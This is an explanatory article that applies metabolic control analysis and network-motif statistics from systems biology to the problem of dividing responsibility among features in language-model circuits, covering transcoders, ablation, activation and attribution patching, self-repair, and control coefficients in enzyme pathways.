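# Metabolic control analysis and network motifs as tools for studying feature circuits in language models

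## Feature circuits and the problem of shared responsibility

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns features, which are units of a model's internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of Texas. A feature circuit is a set of features, and the directed effects among them, that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually want to know how much of the behaviour each feature accounts for, but this is hard to determine because features affect one another and sometimes substitute for one another. Systems biologists faced much the same problem with enzymes and genes, and two of their quantitative tools, metabolic control analysis and network motif statistics, may also be useful for studying feature circuits.

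### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part, a group of attention heads working in parallel, moves information between token positions. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes each position separately, using a large collection of simple units, its neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer at one position as two additions:

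x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus every output added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Responsibility can't be divided just by adding up each part's contribution, because attention heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly to their inputs. There is also a normalisation step, which the two equations do not show. Before each part takes its input from the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. If one large contribution is removed from the sum, the rescaling enlarges all the others.

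After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 2.57 means that one token is about thirteen times as likely as the other.

### Features in place of neurons

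Early interpretability work studied neurons, which seem like the natural parts to study, but they were hard to interpret because single neurons responded to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, reports that individual attention heads are also polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot have a separate neuron for each concept.

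Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that takes a vector from inside the model, re-expresses it as a weighted sum of a few directions out of a very large learned set, and rebuilds the original vector from that sum. Each direction is a feature, and its weight on a given token is the feature's activation. A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce that layer's output, so it can replace the MLP in an analysis. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues, the feature activations z and the transcoder's output TC for an input x are

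z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error between TC(x) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero on any one token.

One transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, seems to detect Eastern European surnames, since it responded most strongly to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". To test whether such readable features are typical, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's. A gap of three means little in samples that small, so the case for transcoders depends on their usefulness in circuit analysis. Thousands of neurons, each with its own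 nonlinearity, separate the sparse-autoencoder features on either side of an MLP. With a transcoder, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times a number fixed by the weights.

### One prompt, taken apart

The standard illustration comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They used a form of transcoder with 30 million features across all layers to trace which features were active and how these affected one another. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promoted a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital"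 features both promoted "say Austin" features, which raised the logit of "Austin". There were also shortcuts, including direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin ones.

Researchers call a set of parts like this, together with the connections that produce the behaviour, a circuit. To measure a circuit, they need a behaviour score, a single number for how strongly the behaviour occurs. A natural score here is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of a wrong answer such as "Sacramento".

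The simplest way to test a part is ablation, which means setting its activity to zero or to a typical value and measuring how far the score falls. Lindsey and colleagues used a harsher version, setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Both results fit the circuit as drawn. But this is a favourable example, as the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

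Activation patching makes a more specific comparison than ablation. It uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in the detail of interest. Here the corrupted prompt could have "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so that the right answer becomes Sacramento. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns it on one prompt with one component's activity replaced by its value from the other. Papers differ in which run they patch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes putting corrupted activity into the clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The main procedure in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) puts clean activity into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. Lindsey and colleagues did something close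 to patching when they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on California features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The lesser problem with patching every component separately is the amount of compute it takes, since each component needs an extra run of the model and there can be millions of features.

### Why the shares do not add up

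Suppose a behaviour score of 4 falls to 0 when two particular features are both removed. How much the score falls when only one is removed depends on how the two features combine. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| How features A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of the two losses | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own part | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
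| The score needs both at once | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A acts only through B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Single removals give shares of a whole only when each feature adds its own part to the score. When the score needs both features, the shares total 200 percent. When either feature is enough, the shares total zero, and a researcher who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Single removals also cannot distinguish a pair of jointly necessary features from a chain in which one feature works through the other, because both give the same numbers. The Dallas circuit contains structures that could produce every row of the table: a chain from Dallas through Texas, a point where "Texas" and "capital" combine, and a shortcut that might carry the answer if the Texas route failed.

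Real language models can compensate for ablated components, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a well-studied GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the correct name, yet ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28, about a tenth of it, because eight other heads that contribute fairly little in the intact model compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

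Features are finer and cleaner units than those attention heads, but the limited evidence so far suggests that they may not combine more simply. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in some layers, removing the two strongest French features together hurt the model's predictions of French text by more than the sum of the two separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly the sum. The paper concludes that features of any one language reinforce each other in this way, but a result that holds only in some layers is weak support for such a general claim.

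*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar test on features for people's names in GPT-2. Removing one feature lowered the score by 0.67 logits on average when its preferred name was the right answer. Removing fifteen at once lowered the average score over the whole test set only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4 percent of the prompts right. The drop is small partly because the average includes prompts about other names, on which a given name's feature has no effect. Even so, removing the features that seemed responsible for the score left most of it intact.

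The usual correction for two components is an interaction term, which is the joint loss minus the two individual losses. In the table, it is 0 where each feature adds its own part, minus 4 where the score needs both or where A works through B, and plus 4 where either is enough. Every subset of two or more components can have its own interaction, so the eleven heads in the example from Gong and colleagues could have 2,036 interaction terms. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that scoring every set is infeasible for real models, while scores for single components can miss genuine causes.

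The distortion can be so large that ablating a whole set of components has less effect than ablating part of it. In an experiment in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), ablating every attention head lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit's heads did, on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Treating single-component scores as shares of a fixed total cannot explain this result.

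### What biologists had already tried

The same problem arises in a metabolic pathway, where each enzyme speeds up one reaction and the product of that reaction feeds the next. Removing any enzyme from an unbranched pathway stops the whole flow, so a removal experiment gives every enzyme 100 percent of the credit. A slight change in the amount of one enzyme shifts the concentrations of the substances along the pathway until all the reactions run at a new common rate. Metabolic control analysis, which goes back to work by Henrik Kacser and James Burns in 1973 and by Reinhart Heinrich and Tom Rapoport soon after, uses small changes like this to calculate each enzyme's control coefficient, which is the percentage change in the flow per one percent change in the amount of that enzyme. *Simple Proofs of the Summation and Connectivity Theorems in Metabolic Control Analysis* (2025) gives conditions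 under which the coefficients of all the enzymes on a steady flow add up to exactly 1, unlike the credit assigned by single removals.

Genes switch one another on and off in networks too complex to read by eye, and biologists wanted to know which small wiring patterns in them were not due to chance. IEEE's *Network motifs* defines motifs as small patterns of connection that occur far more often in a network than in comparable random ones. Ron Milo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002, with examples from gene regulation, food webs and electronic circuits.

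### How far the borrowing has gone

Interpretability researchers already use biological language freely, with some hedging. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking the comparison too literally. They also made a first, informal use of motifs. Dallas features act on Austin features both directly and through Texas features, a pattern that the biologist Uri Alon's taxonomy classes as a coherent feedforward loop and that is common in living systems. There has since been at least one systematic attempt to count such patterns in attribution graphs, the diagrams of features and their effects that this kind of tracing produces.

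Outside language models, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, analysed 882,000 three-node motifs to see how their wiring affected performance. The study was about network design and did not examine learned features. *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks*, an essay by researchers who began studying motifs in these networks, reports that they found almost no systematic earlier work. They also worried that analogies from other fields would mislead, since information moves through artificial networks very differently.

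Research on feature circuits has borrowed more from neuroscience than from biochemistry. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for a "disciplined import" of tools from network neuroscience, including motifs, and that researchers should specify what their graphs represent before drawing conclusions. It contains no experiments on transformers.

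In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built networks of transcoder features that tend to be active together in two small Gemma 3 models from Google, and found several statistical patterns also seen in the brain's cortex. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, studied attention heads instead, and call their analogy with the brain "methodological only". In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activity was about twice as strongly correlated between heads that share some of their weights as between other heads in the same layer. This supports the method, since it recovered structure already known to be there. But features or heads that are active together do not necessarily affect each other, and neither group tries to divide responsibility for a behaviour among its causes.

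Of these tools, metabolic control analysis has been applied least to neural networks. The closest work is probably *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which uses a method from control engineering. It approximates a neural network by a linear system around one operating point, then identifies which hidden units respond to the input and influence the output. Its examples are two toy networks with at most six hidden units each. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed metabolic control coefficients for the features of a language model, so any attempt has to start from the definitions used in biology.

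## How metabolic control analysis measures shared control

Metabolic control analysis usually measures how the reactions in a pathway share control of its flux, the rate at which material passes through it. The analysis assumes that the pathway is at steady state, meaning that each substance inside the pathway forms as fast as it is used up, so its concentration stays constant. In an unbranched pathway at steady state, all the reactions run at the same rate, which is the flux.

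Kacser and Burns (1973), in *The control of flux*, proposed measuring control by how a pathway's flux responds to a slight change in one enzyme at a time. Heinrich and Rapoport reached the same approach independently and published it in 1974. Biochemists had traditionally looked for a "rate-limiting step", the one enzyme that sets a pathway's pace. Kacser and Burns objected that the field had no agreed definition of control. Researchers identified controlling enzymes by their amounts, by how strongly inhibitors affected them or by the concentrations of nearby substances, and it was unclear whether these criteria were consistent with each other. The rate-limiting step also can't be defined as the slowest one, because all reactions in an unbranched pathway run at the same rate at steady state.

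The theory separates parameters from variables. An experimenter can set the parameters, at least in principle. They include the amounts of the enzymes and the concentrations of substances outside the system. The variables are the fluxes and the internal concentrations, which settle at values that depend on all the parameters. Smallbone (2013), in *Metabolic Control Analysis*, cautions that a nonlinear system may have several steady states or none. A measurement of control therefore applies to one particular steady state.

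### Control coefficients and elasticities

For very small changes in the amount e_i of enzyme i, the enzyme's control coefficient on the flux J is

C_i^J = (e_i / J) × ∂J/∂e_i

The concentration control coefficient has the same form, with the steady-state concentration S of some substance in place of the flux:

C_i^S = (e_i / S) × ∂S/∂e_i

After the change in e_i, the whole system must be free to settle into its new steady state before anyone measures J or S.

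Kacser and Burns illustrated the definition with experiments by their colleague R. Tateson on the mould *Neurospora*. Tateson varied the amounts of the last three enzymes in the pathway that makes the amino acid arginine. The mould's cells can contain two kinds of nuclei, so Tateson could vary each enzyme by changing the proportion of normal nuclei to nuclei with a defective gene for that enzyme. Near the normal amount of each enzyme, the curve of flux against enzyme amount was almost flat, so all three had small control coefficients. But blocking any of the three completely stops the flux, so each curve must eventually fall to zero. Close to zero, the flux is roughly proportional to the amount of enzyme, and the coefficient is near 1.

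A removal experiment measures such a curve at zero, whereas the control coefficient is the scaled slope at the normal operating point. Kacser and Burns warned that even cutting an enzyme's activity from 100 percent to 1 percent gives no information about the coefficient at either level.

An elasticity, by contrast, describes one reaction on its own. It is the percentage change in the reaction's rate v_i per one percent change in a substance S that acts on it:

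ε_i = (S / v_i) × ∂v_i/∂S

To measure an elasticity, the experimenter isolates the enzyme and holds every other relevant substance at its concentration in the living cell. Elasticities are normally positive for substances a reaction consumes and negative for those it produces.

When a drug or other outside substance acts on a single enzyme, the response of the flux equals the enzyme's control coefficient times its elasticity to that substance. Suppose one percent more of an inhibitor slows the isolated enzyme by 0.8 percent, and the enzyme's control coefficient is 0.1. The flux then falls by only 0.08 percent. An inhibitor that strongly slows an enzyme in a test tube may therefore have very little effect on the flux in a cell.

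### Why the coefficients add up to 1

The summation theorems follow from what happens when all the enzymes increase together. Assume that each reaction's rate is proportional to the amount of its enzyme, so that v_i = e_i × w_i, where w_i depends on the concentrations of the substances but not on any enzyme amount. Now multiply every enzyme amount by the same factor h. At the old concentrations, every reaction runs h times as fast. Each substance forms h times as fast and also disappears h times as fast, so the old concentrations are still a steady state. The fluxes have grown by the factor h and the concentrations have not moved:

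J(h e_1, ..., h e_n) = h × J(e_1, ..., e_n)

S(h e_1, ..., h e_n) = S(e_1, ..., e_n)

Mathematicians call a function f homogeneous of degree m if multiplying all its inputs by h multiplies its output by h to the power m. Flux is homogeneous of degree 1 in the enzyme amounts, and concentration of degree 0. Differentiating the definition with respect to h and then setting h to 1 gives Euler's theorem:

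e_1 × ∂f/∂e_1 + ... + e_n × ∂f/∂e_n = m × f

Dividing both sides by f turns each term on the left into a control coefficient, and so

C_1^J + ... + C_n^J = 1

C_1^S + ... + C_n^S = 0

Smallbone gives this proof. Kacser and Burns originally made the same argument as a thought experiment. If the level of every enzyme increases by a small fraction a, the flux also increases by the fraction a. For small changes, the total increase is the sum of the separate effects, C_1 × a + C_2 × a and so on, so the coefficients must sum to 1.

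*Summation Laws in Biological Systems* (Westerhoff, 2023) derives the totals from the choice of time unit. Switching from hours to minutes divides the numerical value of every flux and enzyme activity by 60 but leaves concentrations unchanged. The coefficients therefore sum to 1 for a flux, which is a rate, and to 0 for a concentration, which is not. Quantities with other time dimensions have other totals, such as -1 for the area under the curve of a drug's concentration over time, which pharmacologists use to measure exposure. Because a total depends only on the quantity's time dimension, it provides no information about a particular pathway. That information comes from how the total is divided among the enzymes.

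In branched networks, some shares of control can be negative. Smallbone works through a model of four reactions. Reaction 1 makes an intermediate and uses up a helper molecule, which reaction 2 regenerates. The intermediate leaves through either a main branch (reaction 3), which carries five-sixths of the flux, or a side branch (reaction 4).

| Enzyme | Control of incoming flux | Control of main-branch flux | Control of side-branch flux | Control of intermediate's concentration |
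|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (makes the intermediate) | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.241 |
| 2 (regenerates the helper) | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| 3 (main branch) | 0.003 | 0.170 | -0.830 | -0.877 |
| 4 (side branch) | 0.001 | -0.166 | 0.834 | -0.175 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One percent more of enzyme 3 lowers the side-branch flux by 0.83 percent, because enzyme 3 consumes the intermediate that both branches use. Enzyme 2 has most of the control over the incoming flux and the main-branch flux, even though it neither produces nor consumes the intermediate. When some coefficients are negative, the set can no longer be read as shares in the everyday sense, and a single coefficient could exceed 1. Measured examples seem to be rare. In comments added to a 1995 reprint of the original paper, Kacser and the biochemist David Fell mention reports of two coefficients near 1 in the same branched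 system, balanced by one near -1.

### From local responses to control of the whole

The summation theorem gives only one equation, so finding the coefficients of several enzymes also requires equations from the elasticities. For example, in a pathway of two enzymes with one intermediate, S, between them, enzyme 1 might have an elasticity to S of -0.5, because S is its product and slows it down. Enzyme 2 might have an elasticity to S of 1, because it consumes S.

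Suppose that S rises by one percent. Reaction 1 would slow by 0.5 percent, but 0.5 percent more of enzyme 1 would restore its rate. Reaction 2 would speed up by one percent, and one percent less of enzyme 2 would cancel that. With both adjustments made, the pathway is in a new steady state that has more S but the same flux as before. The two adjustments must therefore cancel in their effect on the flux:

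0.5 × C_1 - 1 × C_2 = 0

The general form of this result is the connectivity theorem. For a substance that acts only on these two enzymes, it is

C_1 × ε_1 + C_2 × ε_2 = 0

Together with C_1 + C_2 = 1, the equation gives C_1 = 2/3 and C_2 = 1/3.

We can check the answer by following a one percent increase in enzyme 1. S accumulates until the two reactions balance again, which happens when S has risen by two-thirds of a percent. The extra enzyme speeds up reaction 1 by one percent, and the extra S slows it by a third of a percent. The extra S also speeds up reaction 2 by two-thirds of a percent, so both reactions now run two-thirds of a percent faster. The control coefficients for the concentration of S are 2/3 for enzyme 1 and -2/3 for enzyme 2, which sum to 0 as the theorem requires.

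The enzyme that responds less to the intermediate has more control. Reaction 2 speeds up in full proportion to S, so it adjusts readily when reaction 1 changes, while reaction 1 responds only half as strongly when reaction 2 changes.

The method is practical because studying one enzyme at a time gives the elasticities needed to calculate control coefficients for the whole system. In *Metabolic control analysis in a nutshell*, Hofmeyr extends the calculation to networks of any size, where a single matrix inversion gives all the control coefficients.

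### A pathway as a row of resistors

One simple case has an exact solution for changes of any size. Kacser and Burns considered enzymes that are far from saturated, meaning that each has plenty of spare capacity. The rate of step i is then

v_i = (V_i / M_i) × (S_before - S_after / K_i)

where V_i is the enzyme's maximum rate, M_i and K_i are constants of the reaction, and the two S terms are the concentrations on either side of the step. At steady state all the rates equal J. Combining the equations so that the intermediate concentrations cancel leaves, for three enzymes,

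J = D / (R_1 + R_2 + R_3)

Here D depends only on the equilibrium constants and the fixed concentrations at the two ends of the pathway, and each R_i is inversely proportional to the amount of enzyme i. The formula has the same form as the one for current through resistors in series. Differentiating it shows that an enzyme's control coefficient is its fraction of the total resistance.

If the three resistances are 5, 3 and 2, the control coefficients are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Doubling the amount of enzyme 1 halves its resistance to 2.5 and lowers the total from 10 to 7.5, so the flux rises by a third. Applying the coefficient of 0.5 to the doubling would predict a rise of one half. The coefficient is accurate only for small changes, because the flux rises less steeply as the enzyme becomes more plentiful.

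After the doubling, the coefficients are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Enzyme 2 now has the most control, although its own amount and properties have not changed. The label "rate-limiting step" would have to move from enzyme 1 to enzyme 2, and in both states the labelled enzyme has at most half of the control. A control coefficient describes an enzyme in a particular system and state, so it can change when something else in the system changes.

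### Genetic dominance

In 1981 Kacser and Burns used this reasoning to explain a long-standing observation in genetics. Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene. An individual with one working and one defective copy of an enzyme's gene typically has about half the normal enzyme activity, but usually shows no ill effects. In such cases, geneticists call the working version dominant and the defective version recessive. Most inherited disorders of metabolism are recessive.

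Suppose a pathway has 20 enzymes with a resistance of 1 each. Halving the amount of one enzyme doubles its resistance and raises the total from 20 to 21. The flux falls to 20/21 of its former value, a loss of only 4.8 percent.

The geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed that dominance evolved because natural selection favoured it. On Kacser and Burns's account, dominance arises without such selection in any pathway where the enzyme in question has a small control coefficient. The strongest evidence Kacser and Fell cite for this view comes from an organism that normally has only one copy of each gene. When researchers made artificial versions with two copies, dominance appeared at once. Selection could not have produced it, because the organism does not normally have two copies.

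The summation theorem alone does not establish all of this. With 20 enzymes and no negative coefficients, it fixes the average coefficient at 0.05, but one enzyme's coefficient could still be far larger. In the resistor model, halving an enzyme with a coefficient of 0.5 reduces the flux by a third, however many other enzymes there are. *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients* (1996) challenged the explanation on these grounds, arguing that more realistic enzyme behaviour can produce such large values. Researchers have to measure the coefficients to find out whether most of them are small.

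### What measurements have found

Several groups have done experiments like the *Neurospora* one in other organisms. In yeast with four sets of chromosomes, Niederberger and colleagues built strains with zero to four working copies of the gene for each of the last five enzymes in the synthesis of tryptophan, another amino acid. All five enzymes had very small control coefficients at their normal amounts. In the similar studies that Kacser and Fell list in their 1995 comments, the coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.8, and low values were more common.

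One exception is tyrosinase, an enzyme in the short pathway that makes the pigment melanin in mouse skin. Kathryn Andrews, working with Kacser, used genetic variants to change the enzyme's activity and found that its control coefficient at normal activity was not very small. This fits the theory, since a short pathway has fewer enzymes to share the control.

A more complete example covers all three enzymes of one stretch of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose, in the parasite *Entamoeba histolytica*. The parasite depends on glycolysis for energy, so the enzymes that control the pathway are possible drug targets. In 2008 Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues rebuilt this stretch in a test tube from the enzymes PGAM, enolase and PPDK. They changed the activity of one enzyme at a time, measured the resulting flux and obtained the coefficients below. In 2020 Lo-Thong, Charton and colleagues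 fitted several kinds of model to the same data in *Identification of flux checkpoints in a metabolic pathway*.

| Source of the estimate | PGAM | Enolase | PPDK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-tube measurement | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Kinetic model with measured constants | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Larger neural network | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

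The measured coefficients add up to 0.96, which is close to 1 even though the experimenters measured each one separately and the procedure did not constrain the total. The kinetic model's coefficients sum to 1 because its equations satisfy the conditions of the theorem. The neural networks learned only to predict flux from enzyme activities, so their coefficients need not sum to 1. All the estimates rank PGAM first but differ on the other two enzymes, so PGAM's rank is more certain than the individual values.

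Two other results limit what the 0.72 means. An earlier reconstruction of the same stretch also found PPDK important. Lo-Thong and colleagues attribute the difference to the enzyme proportions in that experiment, which did not match the parasite's. Control depends on the amounts of all the enzymes, so results from the wrong mixture may not apply to the parasite. They also cite a study of the parasite's whole glycolytic pathway, in which a longer section that includes all three enzymes had only about 0.2 to 0.28 of the control. PGAM dominates its own stretch, but that stretch has a modest influence on the whole pathway. A control coefficient therefore depends on which reactions the investigator includes in the system.

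It is often impractical to vary the amount of an enzyme directly in living material. In 1982 Groen and colleagues instead used inhibitors to study mitochondria, the compartments in which cells use oxygen to release energy. Each inhibitor acted on a particular step, and they measured how much it reduced respiration, the rate of oxygen use. A step's control coefficient is the percentage fall in respiration divided by the percentage fall that the same small dose causes in the isolated step. For example, if a dose slows the isolated step by 2 percent and respiration by 0.6 percent, the coefficient is 0.3.

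Biochemists had argued for years about which step limited respiration. Groen's measurements showed that several steps shared control, and Kacser and Fell later judged the dispute fruitless. *Control of mitochondrial respiration* (Tager, Wanders and colleagues, 1983) reviewed this work. Most later studies of isolated mitochondria also found no step with a large control coefficient. In intact cells, however, cytochrome c oxidase, the enzyme that consumes the oxygen, has much less spare capacity and appears to matter more. Studies of isolated mitochondria may therefore have made control look more evenly spread than it is in living cells.

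Westerhoff summarizes the evidence as showing that control in most biochemical networks is distributed, but not equally. Control is shared less evenly than in the example with 20 equal enzymes, but a single rate-limiting step is still unlikely.

Grüning, Agostini and colleagues (2025) still use the older vocabulary in *The return of metabolism*, a recent review of glycolysis. They call the enzyme phosphofructokinase "a key controlling step" and name eleven substances that activate or inhibit it. Such a list is evidence of large or numerous elasticities. Kacser and Burns had already warned that a high elasticity does not make an enzyme important for the flux, because its control coefficient matters equally. An enzyme can be elaborately regulated and still have little control over the flux in the cell's usual state.

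Control can also shift between enzymes as a pathway evolves. In *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, Orlenko, Teufel and colleagues (2016) simulated the evolution of a five-reaction pathway that partly resembled glycolysis. Selection favoured a steady flux, and most mutations that had an effect made an enzyme worse. An enzyme with spare activity could accumulate damage until it began to limit the flux, and selection then acted on it. In these simulations, every step was rate-limiting at some point, but none for long. When the researchers added selection against a build-up of one harmful intermediate, the reaction that produced it was rate-limiting in 70 percent of generations, but still only in short spells. The model is simplified and has no branches, but it suggests that the enzyme with the most control may differ between related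 species.

### When the sum rule needs changing

The proof of the summation theorems assumed that each rate is proportional to the amount of one enzyme. Some enzymes break this assumption because they work only in pairs. If most of the molecules are unpaired at any moment, the reaction rate is proportional to the square of the enzyme's amount. Suppose enzyme 1 in the two-enzyme pathway above behaves like this. One percent more of it now speeds up its reaction by two percent, so its control coefficient doubles from 2/3 to 4/3. Enzyme 2's coefficient is still 1/3, so the two add up to 5/3.

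The rule holds again if one divides the change in flux by the change that the same intervention would cause in the isolated reaction's rate, rather than by the change in the enzyme's amount. Hofmeyr defines control coefficients this way. In the example, the coefficient of enzyme 1 returns to 2/3 and the total to 1. However, these coefficients measure the control exerted by reactions, so an experimenter who can only change enzyme amounts still needs to know how each amount affects its reaction's rate.

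Channelling, in which an enzyme passes its product directly to the next enzyme without releasing it into the surrounding fluid, causes a different difficulty. The transfer rate can depend on how often the two enzymes meet, and therefore on the amounts of both. Doubling every enzyme could then make the transfer up to four times as fast, so the flux would no longer simply double. The same problem arises when enzymes pass chemical groups to one another. Westerhoff restricts the simple theorems to "ideal" networks, in which every process has its own enzyme and the enzymes work independently. For other networks, he points to a more complex version of the theory that assigns control to the rate constants of individual steps instead of to whole enzymes.

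The list of processes also has to be complete. If part of the flux depends on a reaction that needs no enzyme, or on a leak through a membrane, that process has its own control coefficient, and the enzymes' coefficients alone will generally not sum to 1. The system must also have reached a steady state. If a pathway starts from rest and its flux is still growing in proportion to the time elapsed, Westerhoff's general formula gives a total of 2.

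## How attribution patching and circuit discovery assign responsibility

Most methods for dividing responsibility inside a language model start from activation patching, but patching every component of a large model takes too many runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces those runs with an estimate from a gradient.

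### The gradient estimate

Let a_clean be a component's activity on the clean prompt, a_corrupt its activity on the corrupted prompt, and L the behaviour score. Attribution patching estimates how much L would change if a_corrupt replaced a_clean in the clean run:

estimated effect = (a_corrupt - a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

with the gradient taken at a_clean. The activity is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

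Estimating the effects of all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give every component's activities. The backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the gradients. Kramár and colleagues recommend then actually patching the highest-scoring components, which removes false positives. False negatives are more of a problem, because a component with a wrongly low estimate may never be patched.

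A control coefficient also starts from a derivative at the system's normal operating point, but it describes very small changes. Attribution patching multiplies the derivative by the full difference in activations between two prompts, so its prediction can be well off if the response is nonlinear over that range, as with the enzyme whose amount doubled in the resistor model.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

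Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives, one of which is the softmax in attention. A head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each token it can attend to, which gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero.

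For example, suppose that one token's score is 6 points above the level at which it would get half the attention, so its weight is 0.998. If the corrupted key lowers the score by 8 points, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025 per point, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small. The proposed fix is to recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

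The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the score directly while lowering it through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is -1.8, for a total of +0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is +0.02, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect keeps that part from cancelling the direct effect.

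The method with both repairs is called AtP\*. In the paper's tests, plain attribution patching outperformed every other fast approximation, and AtP\* improved on it further.

### Better estimates

Integrated gradients deal with curvature by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

estimated effect = (a_corrupt - a_clean) · (average of ∂L/∂a along the path)

In the attention example, the path crosses the steep part of the softmax curve, so the average slope reflects the drop that the starting slope did not. The method has versions for individual components and for the connections between them, as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains. The most common version, EAP-IG, scores connections and usually moves the input vectors from one prompt to the other in about five steps.

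*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer, using rules designed to keep the total constant. The technique's designers imposed this sum rule, whereas the summation theorems of metabolic control analysis follow from how the system behaves.

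In a transformer, the rules treat attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. On 100 prompt pairs from the indirect-object task (the "Mary and John" sentences), using relevance coefficients raised the correlation between attribution patching's estimates and activation patching's results from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. The gains were smaller for components other than MLP outputs and the residual stream. Because attention weights are held constant, a component gets no credit for changing where a head attends, which is the kind of effect that AtP\* is designed to recover.

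More recent work suggests that repairing individual steps isn't enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the score to second order and find that the main error is

error ≈ ½ δᵀ H δ

where δ is the change in the component's activity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. H depends on everything downstream of the component. Across three model families, this network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone gave errors above 750 percent, worse than making no correction.

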